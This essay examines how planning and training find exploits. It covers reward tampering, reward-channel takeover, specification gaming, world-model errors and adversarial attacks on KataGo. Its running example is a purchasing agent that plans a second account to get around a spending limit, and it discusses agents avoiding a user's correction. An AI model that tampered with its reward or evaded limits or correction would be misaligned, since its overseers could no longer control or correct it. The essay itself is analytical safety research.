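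The two distinctions classify evolution differently. Evolution is selection because it tests many candidates, but it searches the territory because each genome must be tried in a living organism. Training a robot's controller in a physics simulator is also selection, but it searches a map. Wentworth prefers his own distinction because alternatives that nobody tries exist only in some model. His distinction is also more useful for exploits, since only failed attempts in the territory can cost money or alert someone.

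Building a model of an environment takes work, but a planner can use the model for purposes its maker didn't have in mind. An agent that learns how a payment system works by processing honest invoices may already know enough to plan a way around the spending limit. Trying actions in the environment itself relies on fewer assumptions. A model can be wrong because the data behind it was measured or recorded incorrectly, while direct search depends only on measuring the result of each action accurately.

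One commenter on Wentworth's essay pointed out that a list of weights is useless if the task is to find the most beautiful rock. A planner's world model is likewise useless for finding an exploit that depends on something the model leaves out. Others thought the distinction was one of degree. Someone looking for an ice cream stand may use both a phone map and their eyes, and one commenter argued that even this search takes place entirely in a map, because the brain combines the two into a single picture of where to go. The distinction is still clear enough in practice, and depends on whether an alternative has to happen before the searcher can evaluate it.

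### Small or large changes, real or imagined trials

Comparisons of training with planning tend to mix up two independent differences: whether a search makes small or large changes to what it already has, and whether it learns from real or imagined trials. These give four combinations.

| | Real trials | Imagined trials |
|---|---|---|
| **Small changes** | Gradient training | Planning by gradients through a world model |
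| **Large changes** | Random or evolutionary trials with large changes | Tree search; verbal reasoning |

"Real" here means that the feedback comes from actual data or actions. Gradient training counts, even though it calculates the effect of a parameter change without making the change first. Evolution often makes small changes too, so only its large mutations belong in the bottom row.

Verbal reasoning is in the same cell as tree search because a sentence can describe a drastic change as easily as a slight one. "Open a second account" takes no more words than "phrase the request more politely". The world model here is whatever the reasoner knows about accounts and managers. But a reasoner that can describe distant alternatives won't necessarily think of them. A language model's habits affect which ideas it writes down as well as which actions it takes.

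Gradient training and tree search are in opposite corners of the table, so if tree search finds an exploit that gradient training misses, that comparison alone can't show whether imagination or the size of the changes made the difference. Methods in the other two corners can help separate the two effects.

### Planning by gradients is local too

A planner can use gradients if its world model is a neural network. It keeps the network's parameters fixed and adjusts the actions. To reach a goal $g$ in $T$ steps, it starts from some sequence of actions, simulates the resulting state $\hat s_T$, and uses backpropagation to find small changes to the actions that would reduce the squared distance $\|\hat s_T - g\|^2$.

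Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, studied why this often fails. One task was Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. To succeed, the agent often has to move away from the goal before approaching it, so a planner that makes small improvements can end up with a plan that gets close to the goal and then can't get any closer. In tasks with walls, heading straight for the goal can cause the same problem. The planner gets stuck like the parameter in the shallow valley, even though it is only imagining these plans.

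Long plans add a numerical problem. The gradient for an early action passes backward through every later prediction, and each one multiplies it by some factor. Over 49 steps, a constant factor of 1.2 would increase the gradient about 7,600-fold, while a factor of 0.8 would shrink it to less than a fifty-thousandth of its original size.

The researchers also found that gradients could lead the planner to exploit the world model. For some situations far from the goal, a tiny change to the numbers describing the situation could make the model predict reaching the goal in one step, even with the action set to zero. *GRASP*, a conference poster by Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, explains that real situations occupy only a small part of the space of numbers that could describe a situation, and training teaches the model little about the rest. Actions have far fewer dimensions, and the training data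 cover them densely, so gradients with respect to actions are more reliable.

Their planner, called GRASP, makes four changes:

- It treats the intermediate situations as adjustable numbers too, and penalises any mismatch between one situation and the model's prediction from the one before. A half-finished plan may therefore pass through a wall, as long as the final plan doesn't.
- It adds random noise to these situations, which can shake the plan out of a poor solution.
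- It applies a stop-gradient to the situations that go into the model, so the planner can't use the unreliable gradients. A further term rewards every predicted step for being near the goal.
- At regular intervals, it simulates the whole plan from the start and takes a few ordinary gradient steps.

The simulation from the start is essential. Psenka and colleagues prove that if a loss ignores how the model responds to changes in the situation, its minima can't all be plans that are possible under the model. Removing the gradients that the planner exploits therefore also removes information it needs. On Push-T with plans of 40 steps, GRASP succeeded 59% of the time, but only 1.6% without these periodic simulations. Restoring the unreliable gradients reduced success to 47%. Removing the noise reduced it to 55%, which could be chance if each figure comes from 500 trials, as in the main comparison.

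The table shows the percentage of Push-T problems that each planner solved.

| Steps in plan | Cross-entropy method | Ordinary gradient planning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 99.2 | 100 |
| 40 | 61.4 | 51.0 | 59.0 |
| 60 | 7.2 | 16.4 | 26.2 |
| 80 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 10.4 |

GRASP did best on the longest plans and was usually faster than the others, but it still failed on about nine in ten of the 80-step problems. Success here means reaching the goal according to the world model, so these figures measure the search and not whether the plans would work in the real environment.

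Gradient planning also needs a score that changes smoothly as the plan changes. Distance to the goal provides such a score at every step, much as intermediate rewards do in training. If an exploit raises the score only once it is complete, a gradient planner has almost no gradient to follow, even with a perfect world model.

### From six steps to twenty

A planner that tries every sequence can easily find the exploit with six steps and four choices per step, which has a reward of 10, because there are only $4^6 = 4{,}096$ sequences. At a thousand simulated sequences per second, it would check them all in about four seconds. Training the agent with the 1% habit would have taken about 2,700 years to produce a first success.

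Most of this advantage comes from trying every sequence, not from imagining them. An agent that tried all 4,096 sequences in the training simulator would also find the exploit, in about six minutes. Training took so long because it sampled sequences according to the agent's habits, and a planner that proposed plans with the same probabilities would do no better. Imagination matters more outside a simulator, where a purchasing agent that tried one sequence per working day would need about 16 years to try them all, and somebody would probably notice the failures before it finished.

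The planner also needs a correct world model, which it might not be able to learn from its own experience. An agent with that habit gets through the first three steps once in a million episodes and the first five once in ten billion, so it would have almost no data about what happens near the end. It could still predict the result if the later steps followed rules it had learned elsewhere, such as from a manual or from other accounts at the same bank.

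At twenty steps, there are about $10^{12}$ sequences, and checking them all at the same speed would take about 35 years. Thirty steps would take about 36 million years. A planner can avoid most of this work if the problem has the right structure.

If the planner can immediately recognise a wrong action as a dead end, it doesn't have to explore what follows. Testing four actions at each of twenty steps then takes 80 predictions. If mistakes become apparent only at the end, the planner may still be able to work backward from the payoff by finding which situations and actions would lead to it. This takes little computation when each situation has few possible predecessors. The planner can also search ten steps forward from the present and ten steps backward from the payoff, looking for a situation that both searches reach. This involves about two million partial sequences instead of a trillion.

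Subgoals reduce the work further. If the planner knows three useful milestones that divide the plan into four stages of five steps, it can search each stage separately. Each stage has 1,024 possibilities, for a total of 4,096, the same number as for the whole six-step exploit. Wentworth explains that a planner might find such milestones without help by ignoring most of the constraints on a problem, solving the easier problem, and using that solution to guide the full search. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which suggests where to look first. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle can be split at places in between, such as San Francisco or Portland, and the planner can use the same search for each part.

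Wentworth also argues that such shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with a crowded calendar should look for a free slot first, whether they are planning a meeting or a trip to the cinema. A planner that learned from legitimate payments which approvals take longest could use that knowledge just as well to plan an exploit.

These methods fail when a problem has no structure to use. A program that stores a scrambled version of a password lets a planner check any guess perfectly. But if the scrambling is good, a nearly correct guess looks no better than any other wrong guess, and the planner can't work backward from the stored version. A planner can therefore have a perfect world model and still not reach an exploit.

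### Predicting the effects of tampering

An agent could also interfere with the process that calculates its reward, which Everitt and colleagues call reward tampering. They distinguish this from gaming a badly designed reward, as the CoastRunners boat did without changing the scoring rules. In their theory, an agent can tamper by changing the reward function, which is usually a program on a nearby computer, or by feeding that program false information. A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code through an exact sequence of moves, and a capable agent might use it to set its own score. A self-driving car might find a fault in its satellite receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived.

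In this theory, an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise the reward it observes. Everitt and colleagues check for such goals using diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. If no path leads from an action through the reward function to a later reward, the agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with that function. A path doesn't prove that the agent has the goal, so the diagrams can only rule such goals out.

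Their main example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

$$R = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal})$$

The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward settings are $\theta_{\text{rock}} = 1$ and $\theta_{\text{diamond}} = -1$. Visiting the user corrects both settings. The agent can also switch either setting by stepping on a particular square. With two rocks and one diamond, collecting both rocks under the initial settings earns 2 per step. Visiting the user and then collecting the diamond earns 1. Switching both settings to 1 and collecting everything earns 3. A planner that correctly predicts its future rewards will therefore tamper, even if it has never stepped on either square.

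A policy-gradient learner without a world model has to stumble on tampering before it can learn to do it, and the chance of that ranges from very likely to practically impossible. Experimenters in the 1950s gave rats a button that stimulated the pleasure centre of their brains, and the rats only had to press it to discover the effect. Random moves would almost never produce the exact sequence that the Super Mario bug requires. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* describes an earlier grid in which the agent could push a word to change which objects earned reward. A standard reinforcement learning agent quickly discovered this. The theory doesn't specify what kind of agent would act on an incentive to tamper. Everitt and colleagues think it might take advanced causal reasoning, but they leave open that simpler methods could be enough.

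### Scoring with the present reward function

Planning doesn't have to lead to tampering. A planner can predict future situations and score them all with its present reward function, instead of predicting what reward it will receive. Let $S_i$ be the predicted situation at step $i$, $\Theta_i$ the reward settings in force by then, and $t$ the present step. The two kinds of planner maximise:

$$\text{predicted reward: } \mathbb{E}\sum_{i>t} R(S_i; \Theta_i) \qquad\qquad \text{present function: } \mathbb{E}\sum_{i>t} R(S_i; \Theta_t)$$

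In the grid, the planner that uses the present function counts each rock as 1 and each diamond as −1, whatever happens to the settings later. Tampering and then collecting everything now scores 2 − 1 = 1, while collecting only the rocks scores 2, so the planner no longer prefers to tamper.

The present settings are wrong, though, and whether the planner avoids correction depends on what it assumes about its own future actions. If it predicts that the user's correction will make it collect diamonds later, it will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. If it plans as though its present settings will always govern its actions, it gains nothing by avoiding the user. The user then corrects the settings, and the agent collects the diamond as intended.

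Another design uses a counterfactual in Pearl's stricter sense. The planner estimates which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy, and scores its actual plans with that function. The planner gains nothing by manipulating the user, because the manipulation wouldn't have happened under the safe policy. It may still have an incentive to learn what the user wishes, and it could do so by unacceptable means.

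Everitt and colleagues state the assumptions these results need. The reward function must depend on the situation and not on its own settings, and it must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could inspect the settings, an agent might gain by changing the settings to convince them that it will cooperate. The version that accounts for its future changes also needs the settings to contain no information about what will happen next. The models also assume separate time steps and well-defined actions and observations, and they concern agents that learn while in use.

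Fixing the reward function doesn't prevent false inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent can attach pictures of diamonds to its own camera. A planner that scores predicted camera images would give this plan a high score. One that scores its beliefs about where the diamonds are would not, because those beliefs distinguish pictures from diamonds. That works only if the reward function can interpret the planner's beliefs correctly. In principle, GRASP is open to the same exploit because its goals are encoded images. A robot could satisfy one by holding up a photograph of the finished task.

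Everitt, Kumar and Hutter expected that developers could fairly easily convert most model-based methods to use the present reward function, but that model-free methods might be harder to convert. A planner that can foresee tampering may therefore also be easier to design without an incentive to tamper.

### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an idealised agent could conclude that receiving the reward is itself the goal. On the Hear This Idea podcast (*Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*), Cohen explains the set-up with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. The agent learns how its actions affect the reward and chooses actions to increase it.

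At least two explanations fit everything the agent has seen. The reward might be the number on the box or the number the camera sends. The agent could test them by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera. The camera would send a 1, which supports the second explanation. No observation can count against that explanation, because the reward the agent receives always matches the number sent. An agent that concludes the reward is the number sent has a reason to take control of the camera.

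The argument holds only if the agent thinks of the second explanation and takes it seriously enough to test it or act on it. The agent must also be able to reach the equipment, and its expected gain must outweigh the risk that people will stop it. Cohen and colleagues consider several ways to avoid the outcome, including imitation of people and myopia (MONA is one form), and they have concerns about each. In a popular article in The Decoder, they went further and wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. That conclusion depends on what such an agent could do in the world as well as on its goals.

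One objection is that a trained system may not pursue reward. Hear This Idea's hosts mention arguments that models don't automatically want it. Training uses reward to adjust a model's parameters, but a model in use may receive none. Training could instead have led it to value diamonds, or to follow habits that happened to earn reward. The same uncertainty about goals was central to Dai and Demski's exchange about whether a model would aim for a low stored loss. The objection is weaker for an agent built to predict reward and choose actions accordingly, which is the kind that Cohen and colleagues analyse.

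The argument also depends on what the agent's world model predicts in situations it has never seen. In records without tampering, the number on the box always matches the number from the camera. A model trained on those records could predict that covering the camera with a card would leave the reward unchanged. A planner using that model would predict no benefit from tampering, unless it tried the card for some other reason and learned that the reward changed.

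## Planner errors and exploits found only by trying

A world model can also be wrong in the opposite direction, predicting a benefit that doesn't exist. A planner is especially vulnerable to such errors because it picks the plan with the highest predicted benefit, and a plan can rank highest because the model overrates it.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose two plans are each worth 5, and the world model independently predicts either 3 or 7 for each, with equal probability. The model has no bias, since its predictions average 5. But the planner picks the plan with the higher prediction, and there is a 75% chance that at least one prediction is 7. The prediction for the chosen plan therefore averages 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 3 = 6, while the plan is worth 5. With ten plans, the average prediction for the chosen one is almost exactly 7. Decision analysts call this overestimation the optimiser's curse.

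In that example the chosen plan falls short of its predicted value, but the planner loses nothing because the plans are equally good. When plans differ in value, the planner can also end up with a worse one. Suppose the purchasing agent has an honest plan worth 8, which the model values correctly. The agent also considers some useless plans worth 0. The model correctly predicts 0 for 99% of these but predicts 10 for the other 1%.

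| Useless plans considered | Chance that one looks best | Average true result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 7.2 |
| 100 | 63% | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 0.0003 |

The more plans this agent considers, the worse it does, even though its model is nearly always right.

More search doesn't always hurt. Suppose the true values and the model's errors both follow bell curves, with variances $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, and the average plan is worth $\mu$. A plan with prediction $m$ is then worth, on average,

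$$\mu + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(m - \mu)$$

If the errors have twice the standard deviation of the true values, the fraction is 1/5. The best-looking of 100 plans will typically have a prediction about 5.6 standard deviations (of the true values) above the average, but its true value will be only about 1.1 above. For the best-looking of 10,000 plans, the figures are 8.6 and 1.7. Search still helps, but much less than predicted. The useless plans are more dangerous because their errors are rare and very large.

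A planner could apply this discount to its own predictions. If the discount is the same for every plan, it corrects the predictions without changing which plan the planner chooses. It can change the choice only if the planner has an estimate of which predictions are less reliable, usually those about unfamiliar actions, and discounts them more.

Real trials can mislead too, because a bad action sometimes has a lucky result, but repeating the action soon reveals its average result. Repeating a simulation reproduces any error in the model. If a planner seems to have found a way around the spending limit, it may only have found a mistake in its model of the bank, and it can't tell which by simulating the plan again.

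### A Doom player that put out imaginary fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, observed this kind of error in a learned simulation of the video game Doom. In their version, monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They built the simulation from two neural networks trained on 10,000 recorded games of random play. One network compresses each frame into 64 numbers, and the other predicts the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player will die.

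The researchers then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside this simulation. They set the parameters with an evolutionary method that tries many variants and moves towards those that score best. The controller computed each action directly, without comparing alternatives, so it wasn't a planner. But the search that produced it used only imagined trials, so it could exploit the model's errors as a planner could.

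In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that sometimes kept the simulated monsters from ever firing. If a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The model's weak points were easier to find because the controller's inputs included the internal numbers that the second network used for its predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

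To remedy this, they made the simulation more random. The second network predicts a range of possible next frames, and a setting called temperature controls how widely the simulation samples from that range. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in simulation | Average score in real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
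| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters failed to shoot no matter what the controller did, so its score didn't come from a clever exploit. At 1.15, the simulation was harder than the real game, and the controller beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820. Raising the temperature further made the simulation too hard to learn from. The simulated scores alone would have led the researchers to choose the worst controller of the five, so they needed the real game to find the best setting.

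### Keeping planners away from model errors

Most remedies either give the model better data or make the planner more cautious. Ha and Schmidhuber describe a loop in which the controller plays the real game, the model learns from the new recordings, and the controller trains again in the improved model. If the controller tries to put out a fireball and gets hit, training the model on that recording corrects that particular error. Their tasks were simple enough to need only one round. Replanning after every action gives some of the same protection.

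A common precaution is to train several models and distrust any plan they disagree on. In the example with useless plans, suppose the agent uses three models and scores each plan by the lowest prediction. If each model overrates a different, random 1% of the useless plans, the chance that all three overrate any given one is one in a million. With 1,000 useless plans, the chance of picking one falls to 0.1%. But models that learn from the same data tend to have the same gaps. If the three models share half of their errors, the chance is still over 99%.

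A cautious planner can also miss real exploits. The purchasing agent has never opened a second account, so the models' predictions of what happens after it does would probably differ. A planner that avoids plans with differing predictions would reject this one, even if it would work, along with exploits that work only in the models.

Ha and Schmidhuber thought that estimates of a model's uncertainty would help but not solve the problem. It remained unsolved in 2026, when the gradient planner GRASP had to block some of its gradients to keep them from exploiting the model. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the fireball story in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by learning systems. They present it as a warning because researchers increasingly replace hand-written simulators with learned ones.

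### A weakness that search did not remove

A planner can make serious mistakes even when it predicts the effect of every move perfectly. KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Its tree search uses the exact rules, so it always predicts the position after each move correctly. But it has to stop searching before the end of the game, and a neural network then estimates the chance of winning. The network learns from self-play, games the program plays against itself, to imitate the moves that the search chose and to predict who won.

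In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. They then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and trained a new adversary against this patched version. This took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training.

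The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

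Each visit adds roughly one position to KataGo's search tree, so visits per move measure how much it searches. The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already superhuman. It won 82% at one million visits and 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%.

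Extra search probably helps so little because it keeps using the same faulty evaluation. A deeper search examines more positions, but the network misjudges the ring in nearly all of them until the capture is close, so the search can correct the estimate only by looking far enough ahead to reach the capture. Search may protect better in other games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares agents for a card game that were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them, and attributes the advantage to search. That comparison used only one training run per agent.

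Self-play seems to have left the weakness in place because both players shared it. A copy of KataGo that rates a ring as safe would rarely try to capture it, so the training games would include few such captures. The same thing can happen in games that reward cooperation. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a policy that had learned to rely on agents always moving around each other clockwise. It earned a reward of 240 when paired with itself, but only 4.6 with an adversarial partner that broke the convention.

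KataGo's adversary was a neural network trained by gradient descent, with a method much like KataGo's own. Gradient training could therefore find the weakness, but KataGo's training rarely sampled the relevant games. The adversary played against KataGo instead of itself and was trained only to beat that one opponent. A new, random network would lose every game to the finished KataGo and learn little, so the researchers trained the adversary first against early, weak versions and then against stronger ones as it improved. This made its first wins easier to get, much as intermediate rewards make a long exploit easier to learn.

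The adversary also used tree search, with KataGo's network predicting KataGo's replies, so gradient training alone doesn't explain its success. But it did best with a modest 128 to 600 visits per move, and looking further ahead didn't help.

### Later defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against a May 2023 version of KataGo with 4,096 visits.

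In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, each against adversaries trained to beat the defended program. The first was the developer's own defence, which by then included more attack positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives an adversary's success against each defence when the defender used 65,536 visits.

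| Defence | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| Attack positions in self-play, May 2024 version | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

All of these adversaries used some form of ring. The variations look minor to people, who can easily learn to defend against all of them, but what KataGo learned from one didn't transfer reliably to the next. Training against the known attacks also didn't protect it from a different one, which beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits. The adversary got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition stopped it from recapturing. This attack worked less well against deeper searches.

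The defences did make attacks require more computation. After the nine rounds, a newly trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The hard part is finding the attacks, which in their experiment took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Since changing the network hadn't removed the weakness, they consider self-play a likely cause.

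KataGo's public training run began switching to transformers in August 2026. Tseng and colleagues' result gives little reason to expect this change alone to fix the problem, though they didn't rule out that a much deeper transformer would. KataGo is clearly strong in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but he had a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

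### Exploits that no model predicts

Learning from real results has an advantage over planning when an exploit depends on something that nobody has modelled. Natural selection is the extreme case. A squirrel that eats nuts in autumn turns some of the food into fat, lives on the fat through the winter, mates, and has young months later. No squirrel's brain represents this chain of causes. Genes that make squirrels eat nuts spread anyway, because selection depends on how many young survive, whether or not anything predicted their survival. But selection is far too slow for learning where this year's nut trees are, since even a simple useful mutation takes hundreds of generations to spread through a population.

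The policy gradient needs no model of the world either, so training can reinforce an action that earns its reward through some unknown mechanism.

Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. The algorithm configured real electronic parts on a board and measured each design's output. To make the task harder, the researchers left out capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's rhythm. Designs scored points for producing any output, for a frequency near 25,000 cycles per second, and for a steady rhythm.

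One evolved circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the board's metal tracks as an antenna and amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Those signals happened to be stable for the two milliseconds that the scoring program sampled. Evolution had a starting point because any output, even noise, earned some reward. A planner with a standard circuit simulator couldn't have found this exploit, because the simulator wouldn't include those computers.

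Trials can also reveal flaws in software that its designers know well. In a hide-and-seek experiment from 2020, which Dharna and colleagues also describe, reinforcement learning trained two teams in a simulated playground with movable boxes and ramps. Both teams found moves the designers hadn't intended. Because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall, so that the seekers couldn't use it.

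The hide-and-seek agents, like the Doom controller, exploited errors in a simulator. Surfing on boxes worked for them because they earned their rewards in that simulator. The Doom controller's real score came from the game, where its trick was useless. Whether a simulator error is an exploit or a mistake therefore depends on whether the system is judged inside the simulator or has to act outside it.

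Some discoveries contradict what designers believe is possible. Joel Lehman and colleagues' collection about digital evolution includes a search for varied ways of walking in which a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and moved quickly without its feet touching the ground. In a later experiment with a simulated humanoid, the researchers had assumed that a walking robot's feet must touch the ground at least some of the time. Once they removed the rule that ended a trial when the robot fell, it dropped to the floor and pushed itself along with its hips.

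Stories like these show that such exploits are possible, but not how common they are, because people write up surprising successes and nobody collects the far larger number of runs in which trial and error found nothing.

### Slow selection as a check on fast planners

Real results can also correct a planner that has gone wrong. Gwern Branwen argues in the essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that many successful systems combine a fast inner process, which learns or plans using measures that may be misleading, with a slow and wasteful outer process that selects on what finally matters. A company can plan with any software it likes and judge itself by its daily users, but it goes bankrupt if it doesn't eventually make money. Bankruptcy would be a hopeless way to learn how to run a company, because it reduces millions of decisions to one yes-or-no result, but a mistaken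 forecast can't prevent it forever, however persuasive the forecast is.

People use the inner process because it needs much less experience. PILCO, a method that learns a model of its surroundings and optimises its actions through that model, can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart in as few as 10 attempts, while ordinary policy-gradient methods may fail to do it in 10,000. But PILCO requires too much computation for much more complicated problems.

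Branwen's machine learning example is a 2018 project that trained agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake. Within each match, agents learned from points for events such as picking up a flag. An agent could collect many points and still lose, so population-based training selected among 30 agents by their match results and varied how much each event counted as a reward. Selection would gradually remove internal rewards that led agents to chase points instead of wins.

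This kind of correction needs something that can be copied. Branwen points out that companies vary and fail but can't reproduce themselves accurately, so they don't steadily evolve into better ones. Correction also comes only after failure, and a large company can take decades to collapse.

The outer process removes only errors that lower the outer score. It would discard a planner that kept choosing loopholes that didn't exist, because those plans fail when tried, but it would keep one whose loopholes worked, as evolution kept the radio receiver. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, the outer loops even produced unwanted behaviour that the inner training alone almost never produced.

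## Training on imagined alternatives

If training reinforces an action that a planner proposed, the agent may later take that action without planning. Several well-known systems learn this way, so planning and gradient descent can together produce an exploit that neither would have produced alone.

### Dyna

Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes Dyna, an early design that mixes real and imagined experience. After each real step, the agent updates its world model with the result and then takes $k$ imagined steps. For each imagined step, the agent picks a situation and an action, and the model predicts what would follow. The agent applies the same learning rule to these predictions as to real results.

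Sutton tested the design in a maze on a 6-by-9 grid, with a reward only for reaching the goal. Without imagined steps, the agent learned about one more step of the route on each trip, working back from the goal. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, it had worked out much of the route halfway through its second trip, and by its fourth it was generally taking the shortest path.

The agent still had to reach the goal once by trial and error before the imagined steps could spread the value of that success back along the route. For a long exploit with a single reward at the end, this kind of imagination speeds up learning after the first success but does little to help the agent reach it.

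In a later version, the agent could also imagine actions it had never tried. The model had no data on these actions, so Sutton set it to predict that they earned no reward and changed nothing. He added a bonus that grew with the time since the agent had last really tried an action. Imagined steps passed the bonus back through the maze, so the agent would cross the maze to test a neglected action. When Sutton opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps, only the version with the bonus found it. Planning had led the agent to places worth testing, although it had not predicted the shortcut. Before the shortcut opened, the agent with the bonus earned slightly less reward.

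### Dreamer

Dreamer (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019, *Dream to Control*) applies the same idea with neural networks. Each imagined sequence starts from a situation the agent has been in. The policy chooses the actions, and the world model predicts the situations and rewards that follow. Training holds the world model fixed and passes gradients back through its predictions, much as a gradient planner does, but adjusts the policy's parameters instead of the actions in one plan. Over 20 simulated control tasks, Dreamer averaged a score of 823 after 5 million real steps, while the best method without a world model averaged 786 after 100 million.

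*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version, which applies the policy-gradient estimator to imagined sequences of 16 steps and uses a critic to estimate later rewards. The agent imagines sequences only during training. When it acts in the real environment, it samples from its policy without looking ahead. In the video game Minecraft, every agent the researchers trained learned without human examples to find diamonds, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes.

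*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft without interacting with the game. It learned a world model and a policy that imitated human players from 2,541 hours of recorded play, then improved the policy by practising inside the model. In 1,000 one-hour tests in the real game, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. An imitation agent built on a much more extensively pretrained model made the pickaxe 11% of the time. Imagined practice helped most with the hardest items. But the task rewarded intermediate items, and a fixed series of prompts steered the agent from one item to the next during the tests, so these results aren't evidence that training in imagination can find a long sequence of actions that is rewarded only when complete.

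A world model can help find an exploit only if it has some knowledge of what untried actions do. Hafner and colleagues tested this by giving a model recorded actions only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape, and video without actions from two regions that look very different. In those regions, the model still achieved 76% and 80% of the benefit of having all the recorded actions, on two measures of image similarity. A model that had never seen one of the regions predicted it poorly, so the video was necessary.

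Dreamer is limited in finding exploits mainly because it draws its imagined actions from its current policy. In the six-step example, an agent that takes each correct action 1% of the time would imagine the exploit only once in $10^{12}$ sequences. At a thousand imagined sequences per second, the first success would take about 32 years, which is shorter than 2,700 years but still too long to be practical. Dreamer 4 also penalises the policy for moving away from a frozen earlier copy. The policy can also learn tricks that work only because of world-model errors, as the Doom controller did.

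### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, looks further from its habits. Its network takes a position and produces a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the final result. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, each game then works as follows:

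1. A tree search simulates possible continuations. It favours moves that have a high probability, good estimated results and few visits so far.
2. The search returns new probabilities $\pi_a$, based on how often it visited each move.
3. The program chooses its move using these new probabilities, for both players.
4. After the game, gradient descent adjusts the network to bring $p$ closer to $\pi$, and $v$ closer to the actual result $z$.

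The loss for one position is

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where the last term discourages large parameters. If the network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, the middle term pushes each move's score up in proportion to $\pi_a - p_a$. Consider a sacrifice that the network would play 0.1% of the time but to which the search gives 60%. The push is 0.6 − 0.001 = 0.599. A policy-gradient learner that earned 1 for this move and 0 for any other would have an average push of only 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001, because it would so rarely play the move. The search makes the push about 600 times as strong.

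Most of the computation goes into finding better moves. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training and lost none of the 100 games in their match.

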